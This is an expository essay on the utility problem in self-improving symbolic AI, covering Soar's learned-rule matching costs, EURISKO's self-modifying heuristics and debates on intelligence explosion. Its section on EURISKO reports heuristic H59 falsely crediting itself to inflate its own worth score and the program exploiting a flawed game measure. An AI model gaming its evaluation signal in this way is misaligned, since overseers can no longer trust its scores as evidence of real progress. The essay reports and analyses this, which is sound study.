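In effect, the chunk moves the search for a path from Soar's problem solving into its matcher. Soar can use its knowledge to guide its problem solving but not its matcher, which always tries every combination.

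Tambe and colleagues measured both sides of the tradeoff in eight tasks. They counted Soar's rule actions, which are the smallest units of its problem solving, and measured the match time per action. Multiplying the two gives total match time.

| Task | Reduction in actions after learning | Increase in match time per action | Total match time, compared with before learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic-square | 6.59 times | 25 times | 4.0 times |
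| 2-Queens | 5.21 times | 17 times | 3.1 times |
| Grid | 13.54 times | 17 times | 1.2 times |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.53 times | 6.7 times | about the same |
| Farmer | 11.09 times | 2.2 times | 0.20 times |
| Monkey and Bananas | 6.20 times | 1.2 times | 0.19 times |
| Waterjug | 9.13 times | 1.8 times | 0.19 times |
| Syllogisms | 11.59 times | 1.1 times | 0.10 times |

Learning cut the number of actions in every task. In Magic-square, where the program places numbered tiles so that all lines have the same sum, five chunks made matching four times slower overall. In Syllogisms, ten chunks made matching ten times faster. Learning had a milder effect on total run time, which includes Soar's other work. Run time rose by about a third in Magic-square and tripled in 2-Queens, but nearly halved in Grid.

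Of the several dozen tasks in the history of the Soar project, only the four at the top of the table had expensive chunks, so chunking was usually worth using. Tambe and colleagues wanted it to be more reliable than that, because the project aimed to build a system that could run without human supervision, which isn't safe if the system might at any moment learn a rule that stalls it.

They traced the slow matching mainly to sets. If a point has four neighbours under the single label "connected", a condition about connections can match in four ways, and the possibilities multiply from one condition to the next. The number of conditions mattered less than one might expect, since slow-matching chunks had 23.2 on average and fast ones had 18.2. Checking the conditions in the best possible order cut the time per action in the four bad tasks by a factor of two to three, but finding that order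 could take an hour for one rule, and the tasks still showed a marked slowdown per action.

### A language in which every rule is cheap

A faster matching algorithm can't fully solve this problem. "Connected" rules can describe any network of links, so matching them means finding one network inside another. That task is NP-hard, and in practice the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the rule. Adding processors doesn't solve the problem either, because some rule will always exceed the machine's capacity.

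Tambe and colleagues rejected PRODIGY/EBL's remedy, which weighs the time each rule saves against the time spent matching it, because of how Soar works. Soar cannot inspect its own rules, so it cannot reason about which ones to drop. A filter built into Soar's fixed underlying machinery would sometimes be wrong, and Soar could not overrule it. Their example is a time limit on matching, which might cut off the match for a rule that controls an important device just when the device needs attention.

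They instead restricted the language in which Soar describes the world so that an attribute can have only one value. The four neighbours of a grid point, which were all labelled "connected", are now labelled separately as above, below, left and right. The chunk from the same four-move problem now describes a particular route, say up, right, up, right, and matching it takes four tokens. In general, the time to match a chunk grows only in proportion to its number of conditions.

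The new chunk is less general than the old one and can't be used for a destination that lies up, up, up and left. Covering every destination that the old chunk covered takes (p + 1)² separate chunks for a path of p moves. For four moves, that is 25 chunks, which together need 100 tokens, compared with 340 for the old chunk. For ten moves, it is 121 chunks and 1,210 tokens, compared with 1.4 million for the old chunk.

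The next table gives total run times, in seconds, for the four troublesome tasks in both languages.

| Task | Unrestricted: before and after learning | Chunks | Restricted: before and after learning | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 28.7, then 34.6 | 11 | 26.7, then 8.9 | 86 |
| 2-Queens | 4.5, then 13.5 | 3 | 3.6, then 0.4 | 3 |
| Grid | 23.4, then 12.7 | 17 | 19.8, then 3.1 | 142 |
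| Magic-square | 13.9, then 18.7 | 5 | 12.6, then 2.7 | 5 |

The restriction worked in all four tasks, even where Soar needed about eight times as many chunks. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit, though, because where the restricted chunks were narrower, the researchers ran extra trials on hand-picked cases that Soar had not yet covered. A system working on its own would have to wait for those cases to arise, and needing this extra experience would offset part of the reduction in matching work. Someone also has to rewrite each task in the less expressive language. The guarantee only limits the work needed to match each chunk and doesn't ensure that the chunk is useful.

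### Expensiveness as a defect of the learning procedure

Kim and Rosenbloom, in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, start from a different premise. Soar solves a problem before learning a rule from it, so the amount of computation the solution took is already known. A rule that summarises the solution shouldn't take longer to use than the solution took to find. If it does, the learning procedure must have discarded something that kept the original search short. They therefore treat slow chunks as the result of an avoidable defect in the procedure and look for the step that introduces it.

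They split learning into a series of small transformations, from the record of the problem solving to the finished rule, and designed them so that Soar could run every intermediate product. They could then measure how much computation was needed after each transformation. The amount jumped at three points, and each time the procedure had lost information.

The most familiar loss involves search control. When Soar found its way across the grid, some of its rules favored particular moves. Like PRODIGY's, its learning procedure left these rules out of the explanation because they affect only how fast Soar finds an answer, not whether the answer is right. Omitting them makes the learned rule more general, but the matcher then has to explore all the paths that the control rules had ruled out. The procedure also lost track of equivalent partial results, which Soar had merged and processed only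 once while solving the problem. Finally, it flattened the solution from a tree of separate sub-problems into one long list of conditions, so the matcher began combining partial matches from different branches before it had finished with those branches.

In 1996 Kim and Rosenbloom tested the effect of flattening learned rules in a version of Soar that already kept the search control. On twelve path-finding problems in a ten-by-ten grid, Soar took 0.46 seconds per problem without learning, 1.42 seconds with flattened rules and 0.34 seconds with rules that kept their structure. The flattened version of one learned rule produced 2,916 tokens at a single condition, while the structured version never produced more than four. In Magic-square, Soar with flattened rules could not finish the first of nine sub-problems, because one rule generated more than eight million tokens and the machine ran out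 of memory. With structured rules, it averaged 0.50 seconds per sub-problem, compared with 4.51 seconds without learning.

Kim and Rosenbloom prove that, with all three repairs in place, using a learned rule never takes more computation than the problem solving it replaces. Their rules are somewhat more specific than ordinary ones, though less specific than those learned under the restricted language, and nobody has to describe the task differently. This is the best evidence in the Soar literature for the fault reading of the utility problem, because the slowdown came from identifiable steps in one learning procedure and went away when Kim and Rosenbloom changed those steps. They also had to extend the existing matcher, which could handle only flat lists of conditions.

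### A hundred thousand cheap rules

Even when the match time of each rule is bounded, the total can keep growing as rules are added. Soar researchers use the term "average growth effect" for the slowdown caused by many rules that are each quick to match, which is the same thing as swamping. Under the formula from the planner case, the important quantity is how fast total match time per step rises with the number of rules.

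*Learning 10,000 Chunks* (Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell, 1992) reports the first large test. It used Dispatcher-Soar, a system that works out how to get a message to the right people in an organisation, using a database of 61 employees and who can talk to whom. The system began with 1,819 rules and learned 10,112 more, called chunks, over 200 problems. The number of tokens per decision cycle, which is one choice of what to do next, did not rise, but the time per cycle rose from 1.28 seconds by about 0.47 seconds for every 10,000 chunks. Doorenbos and colleagues tested several explanations for the flat token count and rejected them all. They also said the source of the extra time was unclear.

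*Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (Doorenbos, 1993) describes a system that learned 113,938 rules. Rete, the matching algorithm that Soar used, did not scale well, partly because each new fact affected more rules as the system learned more of them. Doorenbos's doctoral thesis, *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (1995), reports that matching time in the test systems rose in direct proportion to the number of rules, even with the best algorithms then available.

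Rete saves partial results. For each condition, it keeps a memory of the facts that fit it, and for each initial sequence of conditions in a rule, it keeps a memory of the partial matches found so far. Join nodes connect these memories and combine a partial match with a fact that fits the next condition. When a new fact enters a memory, it activates every join node connected to that memory.

Much of that activity can be pointless. Take the courier's card about skipping streets without a crossing if the address is across the line. On a day when no address is across the line, the first condition has no match, so nothing the courier learns about any street can complete the rule. Rete would still run the join node each time a new street came up, and find nothing to join it with. Each check takes very little time, but a library of 100,000 rules may contain a great many such nodes.

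Unlinking disconnects join nodes that cannot currently produce a match. In right unlinking, Doorenbos's algorithm detaches a join node from its memory of facts when the node has no partial matches to work with, and reattaches it only when a partial match appears. Left unlinking detaches a join node from its partial matches when no fact fits the next condition. The two can interfere, because a join node with neither partial matches nor facts has to stay attached to one of its memories. If the algorithm cut both links, nothing would ever activate the node again and the rule would silently fail. *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* (Doorenbos, 1994) gives a way to combine the two methods that provably minimizes the interference.

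The combined algorithm is called Rete/UL. Wasted checks of this kind produce no tokens, which is probably why the token count in 1992 stayed flat while the running time rose.

Two systems learned more than 100,000 rules with right unlinking alone, without a significant loss of performance. With left unlinking added, five of seven systems learned that many without a significant rise in match cost. According to Doorenbos's thesis, replacing Rete with Rete/UL significantly reduced or eliminated the utility problem in every system tested. Kim and Rosenbloom credit this line of work with making it possible to learn over a million rules while match cost grows more slowly than the number of rules.

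Doorenbos regarded filters such as Minton's as inadequate by themselves for the long-term aims of AI, because they avoid the slowdown by keeping the library small. But filters can be combined with faster matching. A filter that compares the time a rule saves with the time it takes to match will keep more rules when matching is faster.

### What long runs of learning looked like

Eight years later, Kennedy and De Jong (2003), in *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar*, asked whether long-term symbolic learning is "doomed by the utility problem". (Kenneth De Jong is not the Gerald DeJong who worked on COMPOSER.) They noted that earlier work had addressed the slowdown over far fewer problems than a continuously learning system would meet. They ran Soar with learning switched on throughout in four settings: simple physics problems, block-stacking, a program that learns to classify chess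 endgames, and TankSoar, a simulated tank battle in which the program repeatedly chooses its tank's next action.

In small domains, Soar stopped learning. There are 5,329 possible problems with four blocks, and in five runs Soar learned its last chunk after 13 to 76 of them. Its chunks were general enough that it no longer met a situation that left it undecided. In physics and in the more sophisticated of two tank programs, learning slowed but continued to the end of the run. Kennedy and De Jong found the same mixture when they reanalysed data from a longer run of Dispatcher-Soar, with 6,550 problems. Learning had stopped in nine of the program's twenty parts and was nearing a stop in two more. In seven others it tended towards a steady rate, and the remaining two had never learned anything.

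Soar never used many of the chunks it learned. In physics, chess endgames and TankSoar, it used 55, 46 and 58 per cent of its chunks at least once, and only 2, 13 and 25 per cent more than ten times. In 1992 Doorenbos and colleagues had found that Dispatcher-Soar reused only 10.3 per cent of its chunks on a later problem, though they note that there had been little opportunity to reuse the last ones it learned.

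Kennedy and De Jong then added forgetting to Soar, deleting any chunk in TankSoar that had gone unused for 5,000 decision cycles. Over ten runs of 10,000 tank actions each, total solving time was significantly lower than in runs where Soar kept every chunk. Soar can recover from a deletion because it keeps its original rules and can use them to work out the answer again. Idle time is a crude evaluation signal because it ignores how much a chunk saves when it applies, so a rule that saves an hour once a year would be deleted. But it doesn't require an estimate of savings, which is where PRODIGY/EBL's filter had gone wrong.

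Kennedy and De Jong also dispute that Doorenbos eliminated the utility problem. They argue that additional rules can slow Soar by increasing the number of branches it has to search, which faster matching doesn't fix. If so, part of the slowdown has come back in another form, as we would expect on the limit reading. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they timed all of Soar's work, and deleting chunks would save time whether those chunks had slowed matching or added branches. For the thesis, Doorenbos had measured the net effect of learning, which should include any extra branching, and still found the problem much smaller or gone.

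### Did the systems keep getting better?

Under the fault reading, a system that can search a large store with little computation should stop slowing down and keep improving as the store grows. The Soar work strongly supports the prediction that the slowdown goes away, but it is much harder to tell from that work whether the improvement continues.

The best record of continued improvement comes from Dispatcher-Soar. Doorenbos and colleagues tested the system at intervals on ten probe problems, using the chunks it had learned so far. After 200 practice problems, it needed a seventh as many decision cycles as at the start. Each cycle had become slower, so the time needed fell roughly fivefold. Later chunks still helped, but less than early ones. The number of cycles followed a power law, in which each doubling of practice cuts it by the same proportion, so the second hundred problems reduced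 it by about the same proportion as the second problem alone. A sevenfold reduction over 200 problems implies a cut of a bit over a fifth per doubling.

These returns are positive but diminish steeply. Soar takes four decision cycles to repeat a problem it has already solved, while the average probe problem still took around 240 at the end. If the same curve continued, which is a large assumption, closing that gap would take more than ten million practice problems.

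The very large rule libraries also do not show that any system became more capable. Doorenbos drew problems without repetition so that the system would have to keep learning, and it reached 113,938 rules. The size of that library measures how many rules the matcher can handle. Kennedy and De Jong likewise recorded how long the tank program took to decide on its actions and how often it used its chunks, but neither measurement shows whether it fought better.

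Most chunks spell out answers that Soar could already have reached with more time, so they improve only its speed. Dispatcher-Soar is a partial exception. About 38 per cent of its chunks stored the results of database queries, and it solved 42 of the 200 problems without consulting the database. It acquired new facts this way, but only ones that someone had already written down about an organisation of 61 people.

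Soar learns only when it reaches an impasse, so it stops learning in a small domain like block-stacking once its rules cover every situation. Its stopping there is therefore not evidence of a general limit on self-improvement either. Distinguishing a general limit from an exhausted task would require a task with no apparent ceiling, and preferably a system that takes no more computation to run as it learns, such as a neural network of fixed size.

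People made all the improvements that fixed Soar's learning. Soar has no access to its own rules and machinery, so it could not have designed Rete/UL or noticed that its learning procedure discarded search control. Its learning never changed the learning mechanism, so its diminishing returns are returns to practice, not to redesign. Redesign by a handful of researchers removed an obstacle that many in the field had thought would make large-scale rule learning infeasible. A system with access to its own code and the skill of a good doctoral student might have done the same.

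### Does P ≠ NP set a limit?

Because matching is NP-hard, one could argue more broadly that computational complexity rules out endless self-improvement in principle. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made an argument of this kind against Chalmers, though it was not about Soar.

P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as anything in NP, and NP-complete problems are those also in NP. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists expect, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

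Chalmers (2010) argued from human-level AI to AI somewhat beyond human level, and from there to AI far beyond it. To get past human level, he relied on "extendible methods", ways of building AI that designers can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. McDermott (2012) answered with a theorem, stated informally, that no such methods exist unless P = NP. His formal version requires each round of improvement to produce a program that can solve, in polynomial time, every solvable problem of a certain size in some NP-complete class, with the size depending on the round. A method that did this for ever-larger problems would in effect be a polynomial-time algorithm for the entire class, which cannot exist if P ≠ NP.

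Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that P probably differs from NP but that this doesn't matter here. An intelligence explosion requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, but not to solve every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, which people can't do either. According to Muehlhauser, McDermott agreed.

McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit. In *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers answers that the argument requires only a small, finite amount of extension, enough to get past human level. After that the argument relies on the proportionality thesis, and Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to find new methods rather than extend an old one forever. He had already granted in his 2010 paper that physics prevents any such process from continuing indefinitely.

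The replies refute a supposed proof that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but they offer no evidence that returns are high. Chalmers more or less concedes this. He writes that the argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regrets that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

Soar adds a concrete case to the dispute. As it ran, it repeatedly had to match its learned rules, which is an NP-hard problem, and this slowed it down on small puzzles. If P ≠ NP, no self-improver in Soar's position could invent a matcher that is fast for every rule its language allows. It would have to make the language less general or accept that some rules will be slow to match.

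Despite NP-hardness, there was still a lot of room to reduce the computation needed for matching. Most Soar tasks never produced rules that were slow to match. Tambe and colleagues avoided such rules by using a less expressive language, while Kim and Rosenbloom kept the more expressive one and tied the computation needed to match each learned rule to the computation used in the solution it was learned from. Both approaches prevented learning from creating an NP-hard problem, so neither group had to solve one quickly. NP-hardness also has no bearing on swamping, where matching time rises only in proportion to the number of rules. Swamping was the more certain threat to a system that never stops learning, and Doorenbos largely removed it with better engineering.

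## EURISKO: a program that rewrote its own heuristics and stalled

Soar had no access to its own rules, so its programmers made every improvement in how it learned. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University from 1976 into the early 1980s, could access its own heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next, because it stored them in the same form as the rest of its knowledge. A heuristic for improving concepts could therefore also work on heuristics, including itself. This made EURISKO closer to the machine in Good's argument than PRODIGY/EBL or Soar.

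### AM and its falling hit rate

EURISKO grew out of Lenat's doctoral project, AM (the Automated Mathematician). AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality, and 243 heuristics for exploring them. It kept an agenda, a list of possible tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them, and took the next task from the top. It searched for interesting concepts and had no theorem to prove. As *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) explains, hand-written heuristics rated how interesting a concept was by factors such as its number of examples and its links to highly rated concepts.

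*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how AM went from union to addition, and from addition to multiplication. One heuristic recommended studying the inverse of any interesting operation, which led from multiplication to divisors. Another recommended looking at extreme cases, which led to the primes, the numbers with only two divisors. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in an hour.

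After about 200 discoveries, AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were good, which Lenat called the hit rate, fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. Lenat first explained the drop by saying that he had written AM's heuristics for sets and they did not suit numbers. When he added some new ones by hand, the hit rate rose slightly. He built EURISKO to find such heuristics itself.

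### Heuristics that work on heuristics

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes each concept as a record with labelled slots. The record for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had two worth scores on a scale from 0 to 1,000. One rated the gun as equipment, and it fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to make the gun useless. The other rated the record on its usefulness for making discoveries, and it fell from 500 to 400 after EURISKO spent time looking for analogies with other weapons and found little.

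Heuristics had records and scores of the same kind. In one run, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, which triggered another heuristic that recommended generalising anything with a good record. EURISKO copied H12 and changed an AND to an OR in the quick test of whether it might be relevant. The copy passed this test far more often than H12 but was actually relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One ruled out replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another ruled out changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded the results. The first of them stayed in the system permanently, along with a variant of one other.

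PRODIGY/EBL could learn from a mistake in planning, but here EURISKO learned from a mistake in how it made heuristics, and this changed how it made later ones. The recursion was still incomplete, because EURISKO could not successfully revise its main control procedure. Lenat had stored that procedure as records too so that the program could improve it, but every attempt caused bugs.

Finding the right heuristic took EURISKO little computation. It arranged its heuristics from general to specific, and for each task it considered only those attached to the relevant concept or its generalisations, a number Lenat put at around the logarithm of the total. Judging a new heuristic took much longer, because EURISKO might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether it was any good. Lenat estimated that judging a heuristic took about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept.

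### Fleets and circuits

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships, with about 50 design choices per ship. Lenat typed in 146 records describing the game and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. EURISKO varied the design, simulated a battle between two fleets, and proposed rules that might explain why one had won. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If several fit, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others.

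EURISKO's fleet in the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's ships and 5 of the opponent's 20. After five exchanges, the opponent had none left. EURISKO won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and published the final version only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough the first time. But by 1982 EURISKO had some general heuristics to build on, such as choosing nearly extreme designs, and it won again with a fast, unarmoured fleet. This is some of the best evidence in the early literature that a program's earlier learning sped up its later learning, although Lenat had presumably also become better at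 running it.

The tournaments don't show what EURISKO could have done unattended, because Lenat contributed so much to the result. EURISKO worked on the fleets for 1,300 hours of computing time. About every twelve hours, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked, which makes roughly a hundred rounds of human selection. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

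EURISKO's work on three-dimensional computer chips also relied on an expert. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, decided that the program was working at too fine a level of detail and moved it to a coarser one. EURISKO then found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took around ten times as much computing as designing the fleets.

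EURISKO ran for about 500 hours in elementary mathematics and produced a thousand concepts, of which 200 were interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that earlier mathematicians had left little to find there, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

### Why small changes stopped producing good ideas

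In the abstract of *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown write that learning new heuristics by discovery turned out to be much harder than expected, and that the effort made it clearer why AM had worked. Lenat's 1983 paper gives the detailed explanation, which concerns LISP, the programming language of both systems.

AM defined a concept with a short LISP program that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a set of sets checks that an object is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM made such changes without understanding what they meant. In effect, it was searching through short LISP programs. This worked because LISP is closely tied to mathematics, so many useful mathematical concepts have short definitions in it.

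Short definitions matter because the number of possible definitions grows exponentially with length. A language with 20 symbols has 3.2 million strings of five symbols but about ten trillion strings of ten. A nearly blind search can find useful strings fairly often in the first group, but much less often in the second unless they are equally common there. AM built new definitions from old ones, so the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same small changes produced far fewer good concepts.

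Heuristics fitted LISP badly from the start. Lenat first wrote each one as an IF part and a THEN part, and many of these parts were more than a page long. Small changes to them almost always produced heuristics that were useless or worse. Over six years he divided the two parts into many specialised slots, until the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. The same kinds of change then began to produce valuable heuristics. But the set of slots had to keep growing, by about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics EURISKO found.

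AM was failing to produce good knowledge, and even instant matching would not have raised its hit rate. This somewhat supports the limit reading, on which removing one obstacle to self-improvement exposes another. But Lenat did raise the hit rate by changing the representation, as we would expect if the trouble was a fault in the design.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, offers another explanation, based on partly rebuilding both programs. Haase argues that discovery can continue only if a program can use its new concepts as material for the next round. AM's most important step, from lists to numbers, broke this cycle. The heuristic responsible started from the fact that some lists have the same length and produced one standard list for each length, which Lenat recognised as the numbers. AM used this heuristic once. It could detect only a few kinds of similarity that Lenat had built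 in, and its output had no structure for it to work on again. Haase's own program, CYRANO, represented each number as the class of all lists of that length, so the same step could in principle apply to its own results. In 1987 Haase expected this to lead to further discoveries but had not yet shown that it did.

EURISKO's stall is less well documented than AM's. Lenat's 1983 paper reports no comparable fall in EURISKO's hit rate and is optimistic about the program's future. It does say that EURISKO ran out of things to try in Traveller, after which the agenda for that game shrank and the program merged it back into the general games agenda. That may only mean that EURISKO had exhausted one game.

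### The heuristic that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat could not at first see why its worth was so high. Whenever a new conjecture received a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had contributed nothing to the discovery.

PRODIGY/EBL also kept bad rules, but it did so because it estimated their value poorly. COMPOSER reduced this error by averaging over more problems. Averaging would not have exposed H59, because each additional conjecture gave it another chance to record false credit for itself. False credit could also lead to more false credit, because EURISKO was more likely to run heuristics with a high worth.

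Lenat found this kind of manipulation hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, so they could also have changed any safeguard written into it. He eventually put a small layer of code out of their reach, which also limited self-improvement because EURISKO could not improve that layer. When a system can rewrite its evaluation signal, a rising score no longer shows that the system is getting better, but protecting the signal leaves it only as good as its designers made it.

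Protecting the code doesn't help when the measure is flawed. In Traveller, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. This suited Lenat because the tournament used the same rules as the simulation. For anyone designing a real navy, the idea would have scored well but been worthless.

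### Hall and the bootstrap fallacy

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) contains the closest published argument from the failures of these programs to a general limit. Some researchers in AI and cognitive science used the phrase "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit. Hall sets out their case and then rejects it. He asks whether there is a level of ability, which he calls universality, above which a program can keep improving itself indefinitely. He separates this from speed, since a faster computer lets the same program do more in a day without changing what it could eventually learn. A human-level AI's ability to build its equal would not be enough either, because it doesn't imply that the AI could build something better.

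The argument from experience is that people had tried for half a century and failed. According to Hall, systems that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area, and general systems such as Soar got their new abilities mostly from human programmers. He finds it ironic that supporters of the argument most often cite AM and EURISKO, since these came closest to the kind of learning people wanted. He adds that research on programs that write programs had largely died out, and that genetic programming, the one branch that was still strong, had reached the same limit.

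The argument from inductive bias is more theoretical. Any set of examples fits countless patterns, so a learner has to favour some explanations over others, and this preference is its inductive bias. A stronger bias makes learning faster, but it narrows what the system can learn and makes it more likely to settle on a solution that no small change will improve. So any learner fast enough to be usable must be limited in scope. AM is a good example, although Hall doesn't use it this way. Its bias towards short LISP programs made it quick at elementary mathematics but was a poor guide to heuristics.

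Hall replies that natural selection faces the same difficulty as AM. It searches, builds a structure, and then has a larger space to search. By that logic, it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it did not, some technique must keep the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and programmers might be able to copy it. Lenat had tried something similar in one of EURISKO's simulations. Animals hardly evolved under random mutation, but they evolved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations, for example by making thicker fur and thicker fat appear together. Lenat called it a radical idea that real DNA contains such heuristics, and it was unknown whether the idea had any biological validity.

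Hall considers the example of the scientific community the most compelling reply. Individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans and often become set in their ways, but he sees no upper bound on what science as a whole can learn. This also answers the argument from inductive bias, because a community can try many biases and keep those that fit some part of the world. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines. Hall concludes that universality is possible, but that any takeoff would be slower than some writers feared, because it would first require a community of machines at the level of research scientists.

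These replies are good answers to the claim that every learner must hit a low ceiling. They are much weaker evidence about how fast a learner can improve. Evolution took billions of years, and science grew partly because more people worked on it. Hall sees steady exponential growth in the history of technology, but an explosion requires each doubling to take less time than the last.

Evolution and science also have evaluation signals that the learner cannot simply rewrite. An animal can't survive by editing a record of its own fitness, and a scientist can't change an experiment's result by claiming credit for the theory. EURISKO had such a signal for its fleets, as long as the simulation followed the rules of the game, but for its heuristics it relied more on its own bookkeeping and on Lenat.

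### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of EURISKO

In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that EURISKO "may still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built". He considered it more recursive than humans or natural selection, because its heuristics could change even the heuristics that changed heuristics. But each self-improvement led to too few further improvements. He attributed this to a lack of "insight", meaning abstract knowledge that lets a mind move quickly through a large search space. EURISKO changed itself either blindly or by following simple rules.

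The same post gives a numerical example of a self-optimising program like the one in Yampolskiy's example. If the program first becomes 20 per cent faster, and extra speed lets it find proportionally more improvements, each gain is a fifth of the one before and the total never exceeds 25 per cent. This corresponds to a k of 0.2 in the nuclear pile metaphor.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that Yudkowsky had speculated about why EURISKO failed while ignoring Lenat's own theory. Lenat had gone on to start Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand, and Yudkowsky had said Lenat was wasting his life on it. Yudkowsky answered Hanson by listing the titles of his own earlier posts. Yudkowsky, Hanson and colleagues later collected the debate in one volume, which includes Hanson's longer reply.

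Hanson took Lenat's lesson to be that architecture, the basic design of an AI system, is overrated. In this view, programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so researchers should first give them enough knowledge to read and ask questions for themselves. Hanson argued that anyone who thought Lenat had built the best AI system ever should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it. If Lenat was right, a sudden intelligence explosion from a better architecture would be less plausible. Hanson read Yudkowsky's earlier posts as saying that a system should generate specific knowledge from general principles instead of being told it, and doubted that Lenat would disagree.

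EURISKO cannot settle this dispute, because it had neither broad knowledge nor a powerful way of acquiring it. Language models have since acquired broad knowledge by learning from text. That supports Hanson's view that knowledge is important, but also Yudkowsky's view that a system needs a general way to acquire it, since people entered little of that knowledge by hand.

### How much a few failures can prove

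Suppose someone considers two hypotheses equally likely. The first is that every self-improving program stalls, and the second is that programs stall only below some level of ability, which EURISKO was far below. If EURISKO's stall was certain under the first hypothesis and 95 per cent likely under the second, seeing it raises confidence in the first from 50 to 51 per cent. Three independent failures of this kind would raise it to 54 per cent.

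The failures were not independent, since EURISKO descended from AM and had the same author and programming language. Soar's case was different because better engineering removed much of its slowdown. These programs are much better evidence against the more optimistic idea that a system will take off once it can modify its own heuristics, since EURISKO could modify its own and did not take off.

Hall's example of programs that write programs shows the risk of generalising from failed methods. In 2007 he called this area one of the most poorly developed in AI and predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. AI systems now write a great deal of working software, which they learned to do through neural network training rather than the symbolic methods that had failed.

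The reasons AM and EURISKO stalled are also uncertain. Lenat admitted that his explanation was circular, because he had drawn his criteria for a suitable subject from the same experiences he used them to explain. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had run follow-up studies of what caused its successes and failures. Lenat never released EURISKO's source code, and the forum post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) complained that, as far as its author knew, nobody had seriously tried to reproduce the results.

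That obstacle is gone. White_Flame describes finding the files in a Stanford archive in November 2023, after Lenat's death (*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*), and seveno4 provides a version that runs on current computers (*EURISKO*). Researchers can now try to test Lenat's explanation against Haase's and see how far the program gets without its author removing bad heuristics every morning.

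## Neural networks trained on their own output

Unlike EURISKO, Soar and the planners, which stored what they learned as separate rules, a neural network stores it in a fixed set of numbers, so it has no growing library to search. Neural networks can still get worse as they learn. The computer scientist Lawrence Holder offered an explanation in the early 1990s, when he argued that the utility problem was one case of a failure found throughout machine learning.

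### The general utility problem

Holder's *The General Utility Problem in Machine Learning* (1990) defined the general utility problem as a loss of performance on one or more tasks caused by a learning method's changes to a system's knowledge. Part of his evidence came from inductive learners, which infer a pattern from many examples instead of deriving a rule by explaining a single example. The program AQ learns a concept as a list of alternative descriptions, each of which fits some of the examples. Ryszard Michalski found that AQ classified new cases more accurately with only the description that fitted the most examples than with the full list. The program ID3 builds decision trees, which sort cases through a branching series of questions. J. R. Quinlan found that deleting some of the rules from a finished tree could make it more accurate on new cases.

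In *Empirical Analysis of the General Utility Problem in Machine Learning*, Holder (1992) measured the performance of several programs at intervals during learning, including the decision-tree learner ID3, a small neural network, and a planner that stored its past plans as new operators. Performance typically rose to a single peak and then fell more slowly. On a set of breast cancer cases, ID3's final accuracy averaged 91.2 per cent of its peak, and the neural network's averaged 82.8 per cent. The planner ended at 67.4 per cent of its peak speed in block-stacking, so it took about 1.5 times as long as it had at its best.

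These percentages overstate the decline a little. A final score can't exceed the peak, so random variation alone would put the average below 100%. But Holder found most of the differences statistically significant. The later *Intermediate Decision Trees* (Holder, 1995) found that the best partly grown tree did significantly better than the finished and pruned one on 46 of 66 datasets.

For inductive learners, the general utility problem is the same as overfitting. A learner overfits when it picks up accidental patterns in its training examples that don't hold for new ones. Each question in a decision tree divides the examples into smaller groups, so later questions are based on fewer examples.

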